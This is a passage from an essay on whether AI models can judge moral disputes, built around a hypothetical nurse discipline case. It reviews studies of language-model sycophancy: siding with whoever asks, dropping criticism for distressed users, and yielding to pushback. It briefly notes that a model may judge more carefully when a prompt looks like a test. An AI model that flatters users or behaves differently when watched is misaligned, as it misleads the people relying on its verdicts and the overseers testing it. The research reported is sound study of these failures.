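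Four models from early 2025 that write out long chains of reasoning before answering still changed 19.4 per cent of their verdicts on the sample of 1,200.

### When both sides ask

Moral sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell whoever is asking that they were in the right. Researchers test for it by asking the model for a verdict on the same quarrel from each party's point of view. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) gives the example of a 15-year-old who got angry with their mother for going out for drinks without making dinner. In the other version, the mother asks about going out for "a much-needed night with my coworkers". The model told both that they were not at fault.

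The test comes from ELEPHANT, a set of measures that Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) developed in *Social Sycophancy* to study how models protect a user's self-image. Their first results covered only one side of each quarrel. Eight models cleared an average of 42 per cent of the people the Reddit forum had judged at fault, with a range from 18 to 65 per cent. One of these people had left bags of rubbish on a tree branch after finding no bins in a park. GPT-4o called their intention to clean up "commendable".

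That measure depends on the forum's verdict, so a model that was merely more lenient than Reddit users would also score badly. The two-sided test seems to avoid this by comparing the model with itself. According to van Nuenen and Sachdeva, ELEPHANT found that models sided with both parties in nearly half of cases.

The two-sided test has its own weakness, because two people can quarrel without either being at fault. The nurse may have been right to let the daughter in, and the manager right to report it. A model that told each of them they were right would fail the test without having flattered anyone. Klem and Peters reduce this problem by using only quarrels in which the forum had cleared one party and blamed the other, but the test then depends on the forum's opinion again. The second telling can also add something new, as the word "much-needed" does in the mother's version.

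Their main question was whether people get the same answers as researchers do. Researchers usually send questions to a model through programming access, a connection meant for software developers, while the public uses chat apps. Klem and Peters gave four models 1,000 pairs of stories both ways in 2026. The table shows how often the model cleared both parties:

| Model | Programming access | Chat app |
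|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1% | 38.3% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20.4% | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.3% | 43.0% |

For three of the models, the version the public uses was roughly twice as likely to side with both parties. Companies add instructions to their apps, often to make the model sound warmer. This may explain the difference, but the study couldn't test it. Klem and Peters suggest that DeepSeek's reversal may reflect a greater emphasis on social harmony in China, but that doesn't explain why the company's model had the highest rate of all through programming access. A hospital should therefore test the product its staff will use.

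Tests can also mislead if a model judges a case more carefully when the prompt looks like a test than when it seems to come from an ordinary user. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

A different design separates flattery from general leniency. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same Reddit posts twice, once as a stranger's story to evaluate and once as the user's own. One post came from a juror who had recognised the defendant as a bully from college, kept quiet about it and pushed for a conviction. A model called the conduct highly unethical when the juror was a stranger, but when the juror was the user, it said the experience must have been surprising and added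 a mild reminder that jurors should be impartial.

Between 27.7 per cent (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46.3 per cent (Llama 3.3) of the critical verdicts disappeared when the model addressed the person concerned. Shifts in the other direction were rare. This seems to be strong evidence of flattery, though some of the criticism may have disappeared because the model was not asked for a verdict. The researchers asked for an evaluation of the stranger but sent the user's story with no question attached, and Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had found that blame falls to a quarter of its former level when nobody asks for a verdict.

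The second part of the experiment avoids this problem because the only change was a note about the user's mood. On average, a note that the user had been lonely raised the share of withheld criticism by 12.9 percentage points, and a note about distress raised it by 10.3. A note about joy raised it by 7.8 points, so the models were not responding only to vulnerability. A chatbot that waits before criticising someone in distress, as a kind friend might, isn't necessarily doing anything wrong. But the nurse, alone at home after her suspension, would be asking the model to predict what the panel will think, and withholding criticism would make that prediction less accurate.

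Researchers disagree about where this tendency comes from. Cheng and colleagues found that the human ratings developers use in training reward it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which tracks a small open model, SmolLM3, through its training, puts less weight on those ratings. On posts where the forum had blamed the writer, the share of answers that offered emotional validation rose from 4.7 to 62.0 per cent when the model learned to imitate example answers, then fell to 52.1 per cent after the later training on preferences. This is one small model, and comforting people is not the same as clearing them of blame, but the result suggests that developers should examine their example answers too.

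### Arguing with the model

A user can also retell the case after the verdict, by disagreeing with it. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven recent models on 240 short moral stories. Each model gave a verdict, the user replied with one line, and the model answered again. In a control version, they deleted only the user's line, so they could subtract the changes that would have happened without it.

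The models responded very differently to different kinds of disagreement. Compared with the control, GPT-5 mini changed 38.1 percentage points more of its verdicts when the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, but only 4.7 points more when the user mildly questioned the verdict without offering another. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the reverse pattern, with increases of 13.1 points for the opinion and 21.7 for the question. Across the models, resistance to one kind of pressure barely predicted resistance to the other, so a single sycophancy score can be badly misleading.

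An average can also understate how much a model's verdicts shift in close cases. Claude Sonnet 5's verdicts shifted by 25.5 points overall when it was shown the opposing opinion, but by 91.7 points on the ten stories where its own verdicts had been most divided. The nurse's case is probably closer to those ten than to the rest. Claude Opus 5's verdicts didn't shift even in close cases, which shows that developers can build a model that resists a stated opinion. But newer models are not always more resistant, as Sonnet 5 shifted far more than the older Sonnet 4.6, which shifted by 2.9 points.

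A model is sometimes right to change its verdict, because people sometimes object for good reasons. In arithmetic, Huang and Zhang could tell whether a model was correcting itself or merely giving in to the user. One model recalculated under pressure and fixed its mistakes, while another abandoned right answers without recalculating. They could not tell the difference in the moral stories, which have no known right answers.

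Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, try to tell these apart by studying when models yield. Eight models rated 78 dilemmas on a seven-point scale and then read an argument for a different rating. The models moved 30 to 50 per cent of the way towards a rating one or two points from their own, but only 7 to 24 per cent of the way towards one four or more points away. They also gave more weight to a view presented as their own earlier answer. The more capable models tended to resist a majority of other AI agents but yield when all the agents disagreed with them.

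Because people behave in similar ways, Wang and Koch interpret the pattern as a general process of revising judgements rather than simple flattery. The pattern suggests a risk for hospitals that the experiment did not test. A manager who wanted a formal warning might fail to get one by demanding it at once, but succeed by asking the model for something slightly firmer than a quiet word, then something slightly firmer again.

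Longer conversations may weaken a model's resistance in other ways. *Sweet Talkers* (Choi, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a small study of relationship advice, found that two models were less likely to challenge the user's moral position in their second reply, after the user had asked "Are you sure?", than in their first. It found no systematic difference between prompts phrased as questions, statements and commands.

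### The pull towards doing nothing

Some wordings change a verdict by changing what counts as an action. Omission bias is the tendency to judge a harmful action more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) reported in *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* that models favoured inaction more strongly than people did in moral dilemmas. The models also tended to answer "no", so asking the opposite question about the same dilemma could reverse their advice.

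A bias towards inaction could hurt or help the nurse. If opening the ward door counts as the action, the bias favours leaving it closed, and the nurse looks worse. But when the panel asks what to do about her, inaction means no warning, so the bias helps her. The manager could also describe the closed door as "turning the daughter away", which makes it sound like an action. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reuses Cheung, Maier and Lieder's dilemmas because human participants' choices in them are on record. For one story reworded to turn a default into an active decision, it drops the comparison with people because their recorded choices were for the original version.

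The preference for "no" is easier to measure. Huang and Zhang ask whether an act was wrong and, separately, whether it was acceptable. A consistent judge answers "yes" to exactly one of these questions, so the bias is:

β = P(yes to "wrong?") + P(yes to "acceptable?") − 1

Suppose a model answers "yes" 30 per cent of the time when the manager asks whether the nurse was wrong, and 40 per cent of the time when asked whether her conduct was acceptable. Then β = 0.3 + 0.4 − 1 = −0.3, a strong lean towards "no". The first question makes the model look lenient and the second makes it look severe. Anyone who wants a particular answer can therefore make it more likely by choosing which question to ask. A hospital can check for this by asking both questions and comparing the answers.

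### When the verdict should change

A judge's verdict should depend on the circumstances. If the daughter's father had been in for a routine operation instead of dying, the nurse would have had a much weaker excuse. Changing the weather would make no moral difference. Other changes are harder to classify because they may add evidence. In one of the lines that van Nuenen and Sachdeva added, "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way", the speaker admits to earlier behaviour.

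Even the change from first to third person may give a judge relevant information. People who describe their own quarrels tend to leave out what embarrasses them, so a sensible judge corrects for that, and corrects less when the account comes from somebody with no stake in the quarrel. Some of the 24.3 per cent may therefore reflect reasonable caution, though it is hard to see how caution could explain the fifth of verdicts that also flipped when the forum's slang was removed.

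Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, took dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule to prevent harm, such as by smuggling illegal medicine for a sick person, and changed details that might matter morally. Some versions spelled out the good consequences, some described the suffering vividly, and others replaced a stranger with a relative or friend. Nearly all of the 22 models became more willing to break the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that usually followed rules shifted about as much as the others.

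Whether these shifts are virtues depends on who is judging. Most people would forgive a mother for doing more for her own child than for a stranger, but not a panel member for going easier on a nurse who was a friend. Sauter and Schirmer also found a way to turn a model's sensitivity up or down by adjusting its internal activity, so a developer could partly choose how much context counts. That still leaves the moral question of which setting is right. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* makes a similar point about removing biases in general, since somebody has to decide which ones to keep. It considers keeping those that work well in practice. That is a reasonable test for hard decisions, but no outcome shows whether a bias towards mercy worked well in the nurse's case.

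Defenders of machine judges can reply that people also change their verdicts when a case is retold. Sauter and Schirmer tested 132 people and a set of models on the same 20 scenarios, and showed each person only one version of each scenario so that nobody could make their answers match. People shifted by 12.2 percentage points when the person in need was close to them, by 10.5 when the suffering was vivid, and by 8.3 when the consequences were explicit. Most models responded most strongly to consequences. People and models therefore shifted by similar amounts, but for different reasons. A model that agreed with people on the basic scenarios did not necessarily respond to the changes as people did.

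Other comparisons give mixed results. *A moral Turing test* reports that models' judgements shift with the framing of a dilemma much as people's do, though GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, may shift more. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that adding pride to a situation moved models' ratings in one direction and adding fear moved them in the other, with larger shifts in smaller models, while human raters showed no systematic shift. Even identical wording doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet received the same dilemmas as earlier human participants but sometimes refused to answer, so the researchers had to ask them again to choose.

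Van Nuenen and Sachdeva did not have people judge the rewritten Reddit posts, so none of this shows whether people would have done better. It would be unfair to hold the 24.3 per cent against machines as though a human panel would score zero. A panel is also much harder to test, since its members can't forget the nurse's first statement before hearing a second version. The hospital can give a model her account, the manager's account and a neutral one, each in a new conversation. If the verdicts differ, the hospital will know that the case needs a closer look before anybody puts a warning on her file.

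## Whether a machine's verdict is a moral judgement

Suppose the hospital solves all these problems, and however anyone tells the nurse's story, the model reaches the verdict that the best human panel would have reached, with reasons the panel would have endorsed. Many people would still object. Smith, in *No judicial drones*, reports on a study of twelve British judges, five of them from the UK Supreme Court, who want people to make some decisions as a matter of principle, even if the machine would be right. Weizenbaum took much the same view in 1976. The principle still needs an argument, and its defenders disagree about what the machine lacks.

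### A life behind the words

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, thinks machines lack moral authority. In *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021), he imagines a man called Adam whose father is in a coma. The father will probably live another ten years in reduced health if the doctors do everything they can, but his organs could save three people if they stop. Adam can't decide, so he installs an app that reproduces the advice of a panel of ethicists. He does what it recommends and sleeps soundly.

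Sparrow expects readers to find Adam foolish, but not Brian, who lets an app work out the interest on his mortgage, or Charles, who lets a mechanic diagnose his car. Anyone competent could do Brian's sum for him, but a moral dilemma belongs to the person who faces it. If Adam comes to regret his father's death, he will regret his own decision rather than the app's.

This part of the argument seems right, but it applies to human advisers too. A manager who warns the nurse on a model's recommendation has warned her, and can't tell her that the computer did it. The same would be true if a lawyer had recommended the warning. Sparrow's objection to machines in particular is about whose advice deserves weight:

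1. The weight of moral advice depends partly on whether the adviser can stand behind it, which depends on the life they have led.
2. A machine has led no such life, and has no face or body through which people could tell seriousness from glibness.
3. So a machine has no moral authority, and its advice is worth at most what a book's is worth.

The same sentiment can be profound when an admirable person expresses it and "banal when printed on a tea towel". A nurse with thirty years of night shifts might tell a panel that she once turned a family away and has regretted it ever since. If a model said the same thing about itself, the statement would be false.

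An obvious objection is that people learn morality from books, often by authors who died long ago. Sparrow anticipates this and answers that books lack moral authority too. That is hard to accept about a memoir by someone who nursed the dying, but the memoir does little to support the case for machines, because a person lived the life it describes. If readers learned that a publisher had invented the author, the book would lose some of its force, but a passage arguing that a closed door punishes the family as well as the patient would be worth just as much as before.

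Moral advice therefore contains arguments as well as testimony, and only the testimony depends on the adviser having lived a life. Sparrow grants that theoretical advice is equally good from anyone. A model's output can remind the panel of the family turned away the week before, and the panel can check this. Verdicts on other people rest mostly on considerations of this kind, so Sparrow's argument has less force at the nurse's hearing than at the bedside of Adam's father.

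The ethicist Nikolaj Møller tries to refute Sparrow completely in Media Evolution's *On AI Moral Advisors for Sustainability*. Møller points out that a paralysed army veteran who speaks through a machine can show wisdom without a tone of voice or a facial expression. He also describes Henry, a shy Christian with a stutter who advises only his closest circle but judges so well that they are right to follow him. Møller concludes that good judgement matters and moral authority doesn't.

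The example of the veteran shows that Sparrow puts too much weight on faces and voices. But the veteran and Henry have both led lives, so neither example challenges the other half of Sparrow's second premise. Møller's own test of a good moral judge includes relevant moral experience, which people gain by acting and seeing the results. A machine could pass that test only if learning from other people's recorded experience counts as moral experience.

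Sparrow would also reject the supposition that the model's verdicts are as good as the best panel's, because he denies that anyone can calculate how reliable a moral adviser is. If he is right, the hospital can't choose a human panel by its record either. It would have to choose people it knows to be wise, and Sparrow thinks nobody could know that a machine is wise.

### Reckoning and judgement

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith gives another account of what current machines lack. He calls what computers do "reckoning", which is calculation with representations of the world. Judgement, in his sense, also requires a commitment to the world itself. Someone with judgement accepts that their picture of a situation can be wrong about the facts, and cares if it is. Cantwell Smith thinks existing AI systems only reckon,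 though he doesn't claim that no machine could ever do more.

The nurse's file is one such representation. A system that only reckons works out what follows from the file, while a person with judgement remembers that the file describes a real woman and may be wrong about her.

Defenders of machines can reply that understanding may be nothing more than competence. Suppose the model flags a forty-minute difference between the door log and the manager's account, withholds a verdict until somebody has asked the nurse, and revises its assessment when it is told that she made two calls for help. A person who cared about the truth would do the same. The panel members credit each other with understanding on this kind of evidence, since none of them can inspect another's commitment to the world.

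Given this reply, Cantwell Smith has to choose between two claims. The first is that a system that doesn't care will eventually miss something a caring judge would catch. That is plausible, and a model that invents disturbed sleep for the other patients makes just the sort of mistake he would expect. But this is a doubt about reliability, which better models could remove. The second is that caring matters even when it never changes a verdict, in which case he still has to explain why the nurse should mind its absence.

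In *Can Artificial Intelligence Make High-Stakes Decisions?*, DeVita argues that moral knowledge grows out of years of living among other people, so training data can't supply it, and cites lawsuits over chatbots' alleged part in a suicide and a killing. If the allegations are true, the chatbots failed terribly, but a machine whose verdicts matched the best human's would not fail in this way. And, as with Weizenbaum's argument, a machine's reasons aren't bad just because it learned differently from a person.

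Other critics tie understanding directly to feeling. The essay published by Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI argues that people know torture is wrong partly because they have felt pain. Yet people born unable to feel physical pain can also know this, so people can understand a harm without having felt that particular harm. The example doesn't show that a being without any feelings could know torture is wrong, because these people have suffered in other ways.

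### Deciding for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser (2015) give the nurse a better reason to mind. Their paper *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* is about weapons that select their own targets. They grant, for the sake of argument, that such a weapon might attack exactly the targets that a just soldier would. Their objection is roughly this:

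1. Anyone who makes a grave moral decision ought to make it for the right reasons.
2. Deciding for a reason takes a mind that believes and wants things, or that treats some facts as counting in favour of an act.
3. Machines have no such mind.
4. So there is something wrong with leaving grave moral decisions to machines, even when they decide correctly.

To support the first premise, they describe a racist who joins a just war because it lets him kill people he hates. He attacks only legitimate targets, but he would still disturb most people. A machine doesn't hate anyone, so they add a sociopathic soldier who isn't cruel but doesn't count harm to others as a reason against doing something.

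The sociopath is the better comparison, but he is disturbing partly because people expect a human being to care, and partly because he might do anything where no rule applies. Neither reason applies to a machine whose verdicts are always as good as the best panel's.

The strongest reply is that people often judge a decision by its grounds, whatever went on in the decider. An appeal court reads the judgment and the record, not the judge's mind. Panels show this even more clearly, because the grounds of a group's decision may not match anybody's reasoning. Suppose three members agree that they should warn the nurse only if the rule applied that night and she had no adequate excuse:

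| | Did the rule apply? | Did she lack an adequate excuse? | Should the hospital warn her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member B | Yes | No | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If they vote on each question in turn, the nurse gets a warning on grounds that only one of them fully accepts. Lawyers call this the doctrinal paradox. She has good reason to object to the result, but she can still challenge the grounds in the letter without asking who believed them. Purves and his co-authors could reply that each member at least had reasons. They did, but if no single person has to accept all the grounds, it is harder to explain why anyone has to accept them at all.

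A bad motive matters when somebody discovers it. If the panel's chair voted to give a nurse a warning because she had once reported him, she has grounds for complaint even if the warning letter is flawless. A model has no grudges, but it may have learned from past panels' decisions to be harsh on junior nurses, which would be a similar hidden reason for the verdict.

This suggests a version of the objection that doesn't depend on whether the machine has a mind. According to *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024), an article against AI judges, even accurate AI verdicts rest on correlations in text instead of the rationales that a valid decision needs. The objection is then that the reasons that would justify the verdict played no part in producing it. Rerunning the case without the nurse's excuse partly tests this. If the excuse affects the verdict exactly when it should,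 even in cases unlike any in the training data, it is hard to maintain that the excuse played no part.

*The Algorithm and the Tribunal* (2026) treats adjudication as a human practice of responsible judgement, and considers the objection that human reasoning is itself often opaque and added after the fact. People do rationalise, but that doesn't show that giving reasons is an empty practice, any more than broken promises show that promising is. A panel member who hides the real reason for his vote violates a standard he accepted by sitting on the panel. The nurse can hold him to that standard, but if the model's stated reasons are false, she can only report a fault.

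### Forecasting and trust

In 2020 a reader signing as GH wrote to a *Guardian* advice column. She had missed three payments on a student overdraft four years earlier, while she was in an abusive relationship and had no money of her own. After leaving, she began repaying the debt at £60 a month, but her poor credit score still kept her from buying a home.

*The Empathy Gap* (D'Cruz, Kidder and Varshney, 2022) uses GH's letter to distinguish predicting whether she will repay her next loan from assessing whether she is trustworthy. The missed payments don't reflect badly on her trustworthiness, because the abuse excuses them.

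With enough data, a scoring program might detect that people who have escaped abuse repay as reliably as anyone else. It would then raise GH's score, but only because the change made its forecasts more accurate. If such people repaid less often, the program would keep the mark against her, even though the abuse would excuse her just as much. It might also detect that people in Tottenham repay less often when their football club is losing, but a lost match does not excuse a missed payment.

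D'Cruz and his co-authors argue that recognising an excuse takes empathy, by which they mean the ability to take another person's perspective. On their view, AI systems don't have this ability, so they can forecast behaviour but can't assess whether somebody deserves trust.

The nurse's case shows how much the two tasks can differ. If another dying patient's daughter came to the door at midnight, this nurse would probably let her in. A program that scored nurses by their likelihood of breaking rules would mark her as a risk. The panel might agree with the forecast and still conclude that she is the right person to have on a ward at night. A nurse who slept through the doorbell would have kept the rule without earning any trust. D'Cruz and colleagues make the same point with a friend who promises to meet someone at the airport. The friend is no less trustworthy for staying away because their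 partner has had a severe allergic reaction, and coming does not make them more trustworthy if they remembered only because the radio happened to mention airports.

D'Cruz and colleagues make a strong argument against treating risk scores as verdicts on character, however accurate the scores become. They accept that a formula using only age and past missed court dates predicts whether defendants will flee better than almost all bail judges. They also warn that distrust can be self-fulfilling, since people who expect to be distrusted often behave accordingly. For example, a nurse with a risk label on her file might stop using her own judgement, whether a program or a person applied it.

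The claim about empathy is weaker. Criminal law recognises threats of violence as an excuse for some crimes, and a judge can apply that rule without imagining what the threats were like. D'Cruz and colleagues also concede that empathy favours people from one's own group. They think empathy's narrow focus is an advantage here, because the panel is assessing one person rather than distributing aid to thousands. But if the panel empathises more easily with this nurse than with her colleague, the other family may lose out again.

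Their claims about AI's limits also date from 2022 and mainly concern forecasting software. Kidder, D'Cruz and Varshney (2024), in *Empathy and the Right to Be an Exception*, extend the argument to language models. They accept that these models can attribute beliefs and emotions to people and will get better at it. But they worry that the models do so from patterns in text about other people, and the person being judged may be an exception to those patterns. This is a real danger for an unusual nurse. But a panel member also understands her partly through other nurses he has known, and corrects his impression by listening to her. A model that interviewed her could make some of the same corrections.

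D'Cruz later co-wrote a more favourable article, *In praise of empathic AI*, with Inzlicht, Cameron and Paul Bloom, whose criticism of empathy the 2022 paper quotes. The article highlights AI's ability to simulate empathy without human biases. The two papers are compatible, because the later one is about how AI's expressions of empathy make people feel. The nurse could find a chatbot comforting and still have reason to doubt its opinion of her character. The 2022 paper warned that a display of empathy can win trust that a system hasn't earned.

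### Who may blame the nurse

The arguments so far concern how the machine reaches its verdict. A different objection is that even a correct verdict doesn't entitle whoever reached it to blame anybody.

In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), P. F. Strawson observed that if someone treads on your hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if they did it out of contempt or indifference, but you will resent it only in the second case. He called resentment, gratitude and similar responses "reactive attitudes", and thought that they respond to the good or ill will people show one another. He contrasted them with an "objective attitude", which treats a person as something to manage, cure or train. On this view, blame is a demand for proper regard, which people make of each other because each of them can wrong and be wronged.

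The essay from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI uses Strawson to argue that nobody can properly blame a computer, as nobody can properly resent a cat for biting. By the same reasoning, if blame is a demand between parties who can wrong each other, and nobody can wrong a machine, then a machine isn't in a position to make that demand. It could report that the nurse is blameworthy, as a thermometer shows a fever, but it couldn't blame her.

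Philosophers use "standing" for the position a person needs in order to blame someone else, and they mostly study how people lose it. A manager who let his own mother in after hours last month can hardly blame the nurse, even if everything he says about her is true, and neither can the person who drew up the rota that left her alone. A machine isn't a hypocrite, because it has never broken the visiting rule. Its difficulty is closer to that of a passer-by who criticises the nurse without having any connection to her or her work.

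Like many permissions, standing depends on relationships. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a boss, who may give orders to an employee, but the employee may not give orders to the boss. The paper also points out that the company providing a chatbot shapes the user's relationship with it. If a chatbot tells the nurse that she let a family down, any reproach behind the words comes from a company with no connection to the ward.

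A defender of machine judges can separate the verdict from the blame. The model works out what the nurse deserves, and the hospital, which has standing to blame her because it employs her, tells her. Similarly, a human judge who sentences a burglar speaks for an office and needn't have lost anything in the burglary.

This is a good reply for advice. For binding decisions, it works only if somebody at the hospital makes the demand themselves, by signing the letter, hearing the nurse's answer and withdrawing the warning if she is right. If the system sends out warnings automatically, the hospital has sanctioned her without anybody blaming her. In Strawson's terms, it has managed her. She might prefer that for small matters, since few people want a personal reproach with a library fine. But a warning for what she did that night implies that she failed somebody, and she could reasonably want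 to know who thinks so.

### A judge who could be judged

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* that people who judge others in a democracy should be open to judgement in turn. A machine is not, so they conclude that it shouldn't judge people, even if its verdicts are better than a human's.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's main example is the criminal jury. Jurors live under the same law as the defendant and may one day stand trial themselves, so each of them can think "there but for the grace of God". They write that the legal system will be ready for robot judges once robots also stand trial.

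Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, add that role reversal makes mercy possible, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. A night nurse on the panel might picture herself at the same door and decide not to impose a warning that the rules allow. On one reading of the paper, mercy means giving up something one could rightly demand. A model that recommended leniency for every nurse in this position would be applying a kinder rule and giving up nothing. That seems true of the model, but the hospital could still be merciful by accepting its recommendation. The nurse under review may also care more about having a clean file than about whether it resulted from mercy or a kinder rule.

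*Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* (Ebrahimi Afrouzi, 2023) gives the strongest reply. Role reversal serves further ends that AI judges might achieve without it, so it could be necessary for human judges but not for machines. For example, the prospect of facing the same treatment may restrain a judge who is tempted to be cruel or careless, but a machine without those temptations wouldn't need the restraint.

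The reply works well if role reversal matters because of its effects. But Brennan-Marquez and Henderson also value role reversal as a form of self-rule, and the reply is less convincing on that point. Even if a kind and competent official from another country treated the nurse's colleagues completely fairly, they could still object that they were no longer governing themselves.

Human panels don't always meet the condition either. A finance director on the panel will never have to decide at midnight whether to open a ward door. The hospital can at most require that the same disciplinary procedure applies to him. He is then formally open to judgement, but he may find it no easier than a machine would to see himself in the nurse's place.

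Legal scholars who favour AI in the courts tend to think the objection can be managed. Arbel (2025), in an article on how courts could cope with a surge in AI-assisted lawsuits, calls ethical concerns about judges who are neither citizens nor humans "sensible" but thinks that keeping human judges in the loop can mostly meet them. Arbel also regards robot judges as a distraction from more modest uses of AI, such as summarising documents. Keeping a human in the loop answers Brennan-Marquez and Henderson only if that human does the judging. A chair who approves the model's verdict without reading it could face discipline one day, but has not thought about the nurse as someone in the same position.

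### If machines could feel

Most of these arguments would weaken if machines were conscious or had feelings. Whether they could is itself disputed, and Sparrow thinks that nothing a machine produced could remove the doubt. The arguments depend on this question to different degrees, and they also differ in whether they count against advice or only against binding decisions:

| Argument | Does it depend on machines lacking consciousness or feeling? | Does it count against advice? |
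|---|---|---|
| Moral authority | Largely, though a machine with feelings would also need a life among people | Yes, advice is its main target |
| Reckoning and judgement | Yes, if caring about the truth requires feeling | Yes |
| Right reasons | Yes, if believing and wanting require consciousness | Barely, since the manager can decide for good reasons of their own |
| Empathy and trust | The claim about empathy does, but the gap between forecasts and excuses doesn't | Yes, if the manager treats a forecast as a view of her character |
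| Standing to blame | Partly, since a machine with feelings could still be an outsider | Only if the model itself reproaches her |
| Role reversal | No, since a conscious machine might still be beyond anyone's discipline | No |

The objection that a model relies on correlations in text instead of reasons also doesn't depend on whether the model is conscious. It applies to advice too, but it is less serious there because a manager can weigh the reasons a model gives without knowing how the model arrived at them.

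A manager who does this before the hearing, and then decides, avoids most of the objections. The nurse's position is different if she describes that night to a chatbot at home and asks whether she did wrong. The answer binds nobody, but no panel reviews it before it reaches her, and she may take it as blame or forgiveness from something that lacks the standing to give either.

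## Who has the authority to judge

Suppose only the head of nursing may issue formal warnings at the hospital, and the ward manager sends the nurse one anyway. The head of nursing thinks the nurse deserves it and would have written much the same letter. The nurse can still have the warning removed from her file, regardless of how she behaved that night, by showing that the manager had no right to send it.

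In most offices, the power to decide doesn't come from being right. This makes sense for soft decisions, because the people who disagree all think they are right. If being right gave someone the power to decide, a panel member who puts mercy first and one who puts equal treatment first could both claim it. A more accurate machine wouldn't settle the matter, since they would also disagree about whether it was accurate.

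A machine's verdict therefore needs a source of authority besides being correct. That authority might come from the reasons for the verdict, a person who is accountable for it, attention to the individual being judged, public control over the machine's principles, or the agreement of the people the verdict binds.

### Reasons that somebody can defend

Courts in many countries must explain their decisions, and the Brazilian lawyer Northon Salomão De Oliveira treats this duty as a limit on automation. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026), giving reasons is part of a court's power as well as a safeguard on it. In his view, a court may bind people only if a human judge has written reasons about their particular case, which the losing side can contest and the judge can defend. He argues that a statistical system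 can't supply such reasons, however often it is right, because its outputs rest on correlations. It may help a judge but not replace one, so human-written reasoning must still legally decide the case.

Juries are a problem for this theory. In England and the United States, a criminal jury can convict a defendant without giving reasons, and few people think it lacks authority. De Oliveira could answer that jurors draw their authority from being ordinary members of the community. That is plausible, but it makes giving reasons one source of authority among several, so failing to give proper reasons wouldn't be enough to disqualify a machine.

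The point about correlations is also weaker than for older systems. A language model that reads the nurse's file will write about this nurse on this ward. Its stated reasons may not have produced its verdict, but Cox's coin-flipping judge has the same defect. The argument that somebody must be able to defend the reasons is stronger. If the nurse appeals and exposes a bad reason, somebody has to stand by the warning or withdraw it. The head of nursing can do that even if a model drafted the letter, provided she has checked the reasons and accepts them as her own. Judges already do this with opinions their clerks draft. De Oliveira's requirement that a human write the reasons is therefore stricter than this argument supports.

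Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* describes a case in which a care provider claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars from Quebec's health authority. The contract required notice of a dispute within 90 days, but the provider gave notice nearly three years late. An arbitrator dismissed the claim, citing cases and scholarly works that an AI system had invented. In April 2026, the Quebec Superior Court annulled his award and gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator. The court held that people who choose an arbitrator are entitled to that person's own reasoned decision, and that he had in effect delegated his authority by basing his reasoning on sources he hadn't verified.

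The new arbitrator could still dismiss the claim, since the deadline remains in the contract. The court didn't have to find that the first result was wrong. But the case doesn't fully separate legitimacy from reliability, because invented sources also make a wrong result more likely. The court added that AI assistance alone doesn't invalidate an award, and neither do trivial irregularities. It didn't decide the harder case in which the citations are all real but the arbitrator signs the AI's draft without reading it. The losing side would have been denied the arbitrator's own decision but might struggle to show that this affected the result.

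### Somebody to answer for it

Accountability is easier to secure than people often assume. In 2022, a passenger whose grandmother had died asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares, and it wrongly told him he could claim the discount after travelling. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay. By the same reasoning, a hospital that sends out a machine's warnings would be responsible for them, regardless of the software company's contract.

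The tribunal could see that the chatbot was wrong because the correct policy was on the airline's website. No similar reference shows how much blame a person deserves, so a nurse who thinks her warning was too harsh can't prove an error and collect damages. She depends much more on finding somebody who will listen to her objection and has the power to change the decision.

Naming a responsible person may not achieve this. Susienka's *Bearing the Moral Weight* quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung's warning that human supervisors may become "moral crumple zones", who absorb the blame for a system they only partly control. If the hospital makes the head of nursing answerable for hundreds of automated warnings a year, the nurse will know whom to complain to, but that person may have never thought about her case and be unable to explain it.

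### One nurse at a time

Even if a verdict is well explained and a person is responsible for it, it might treat the nurse as one of a type. Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, argues in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022) that this is a distinct reason to keep people involved. He calls the ideal individual justice, which means assessing each case on its own merits instead of generalising from other cases. A program trained on past cases generalises by design, so he argues that only human judgement can serve this ideal.

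People generalise too, since a panel member sees this nurse partly through others he has known. The real difference is how a judge can use a fact that nobody anticipated. Suppose the dying man had asked for his daughter that afternoon and the nurse had promised to let her in. A scoring program with fixed fields for rank, past warnings and type of breach cannot record the promise. Binns's argument is very strong against such a program but weaker against a language model, which can take the promise into account, though perhaps not with the right weight.

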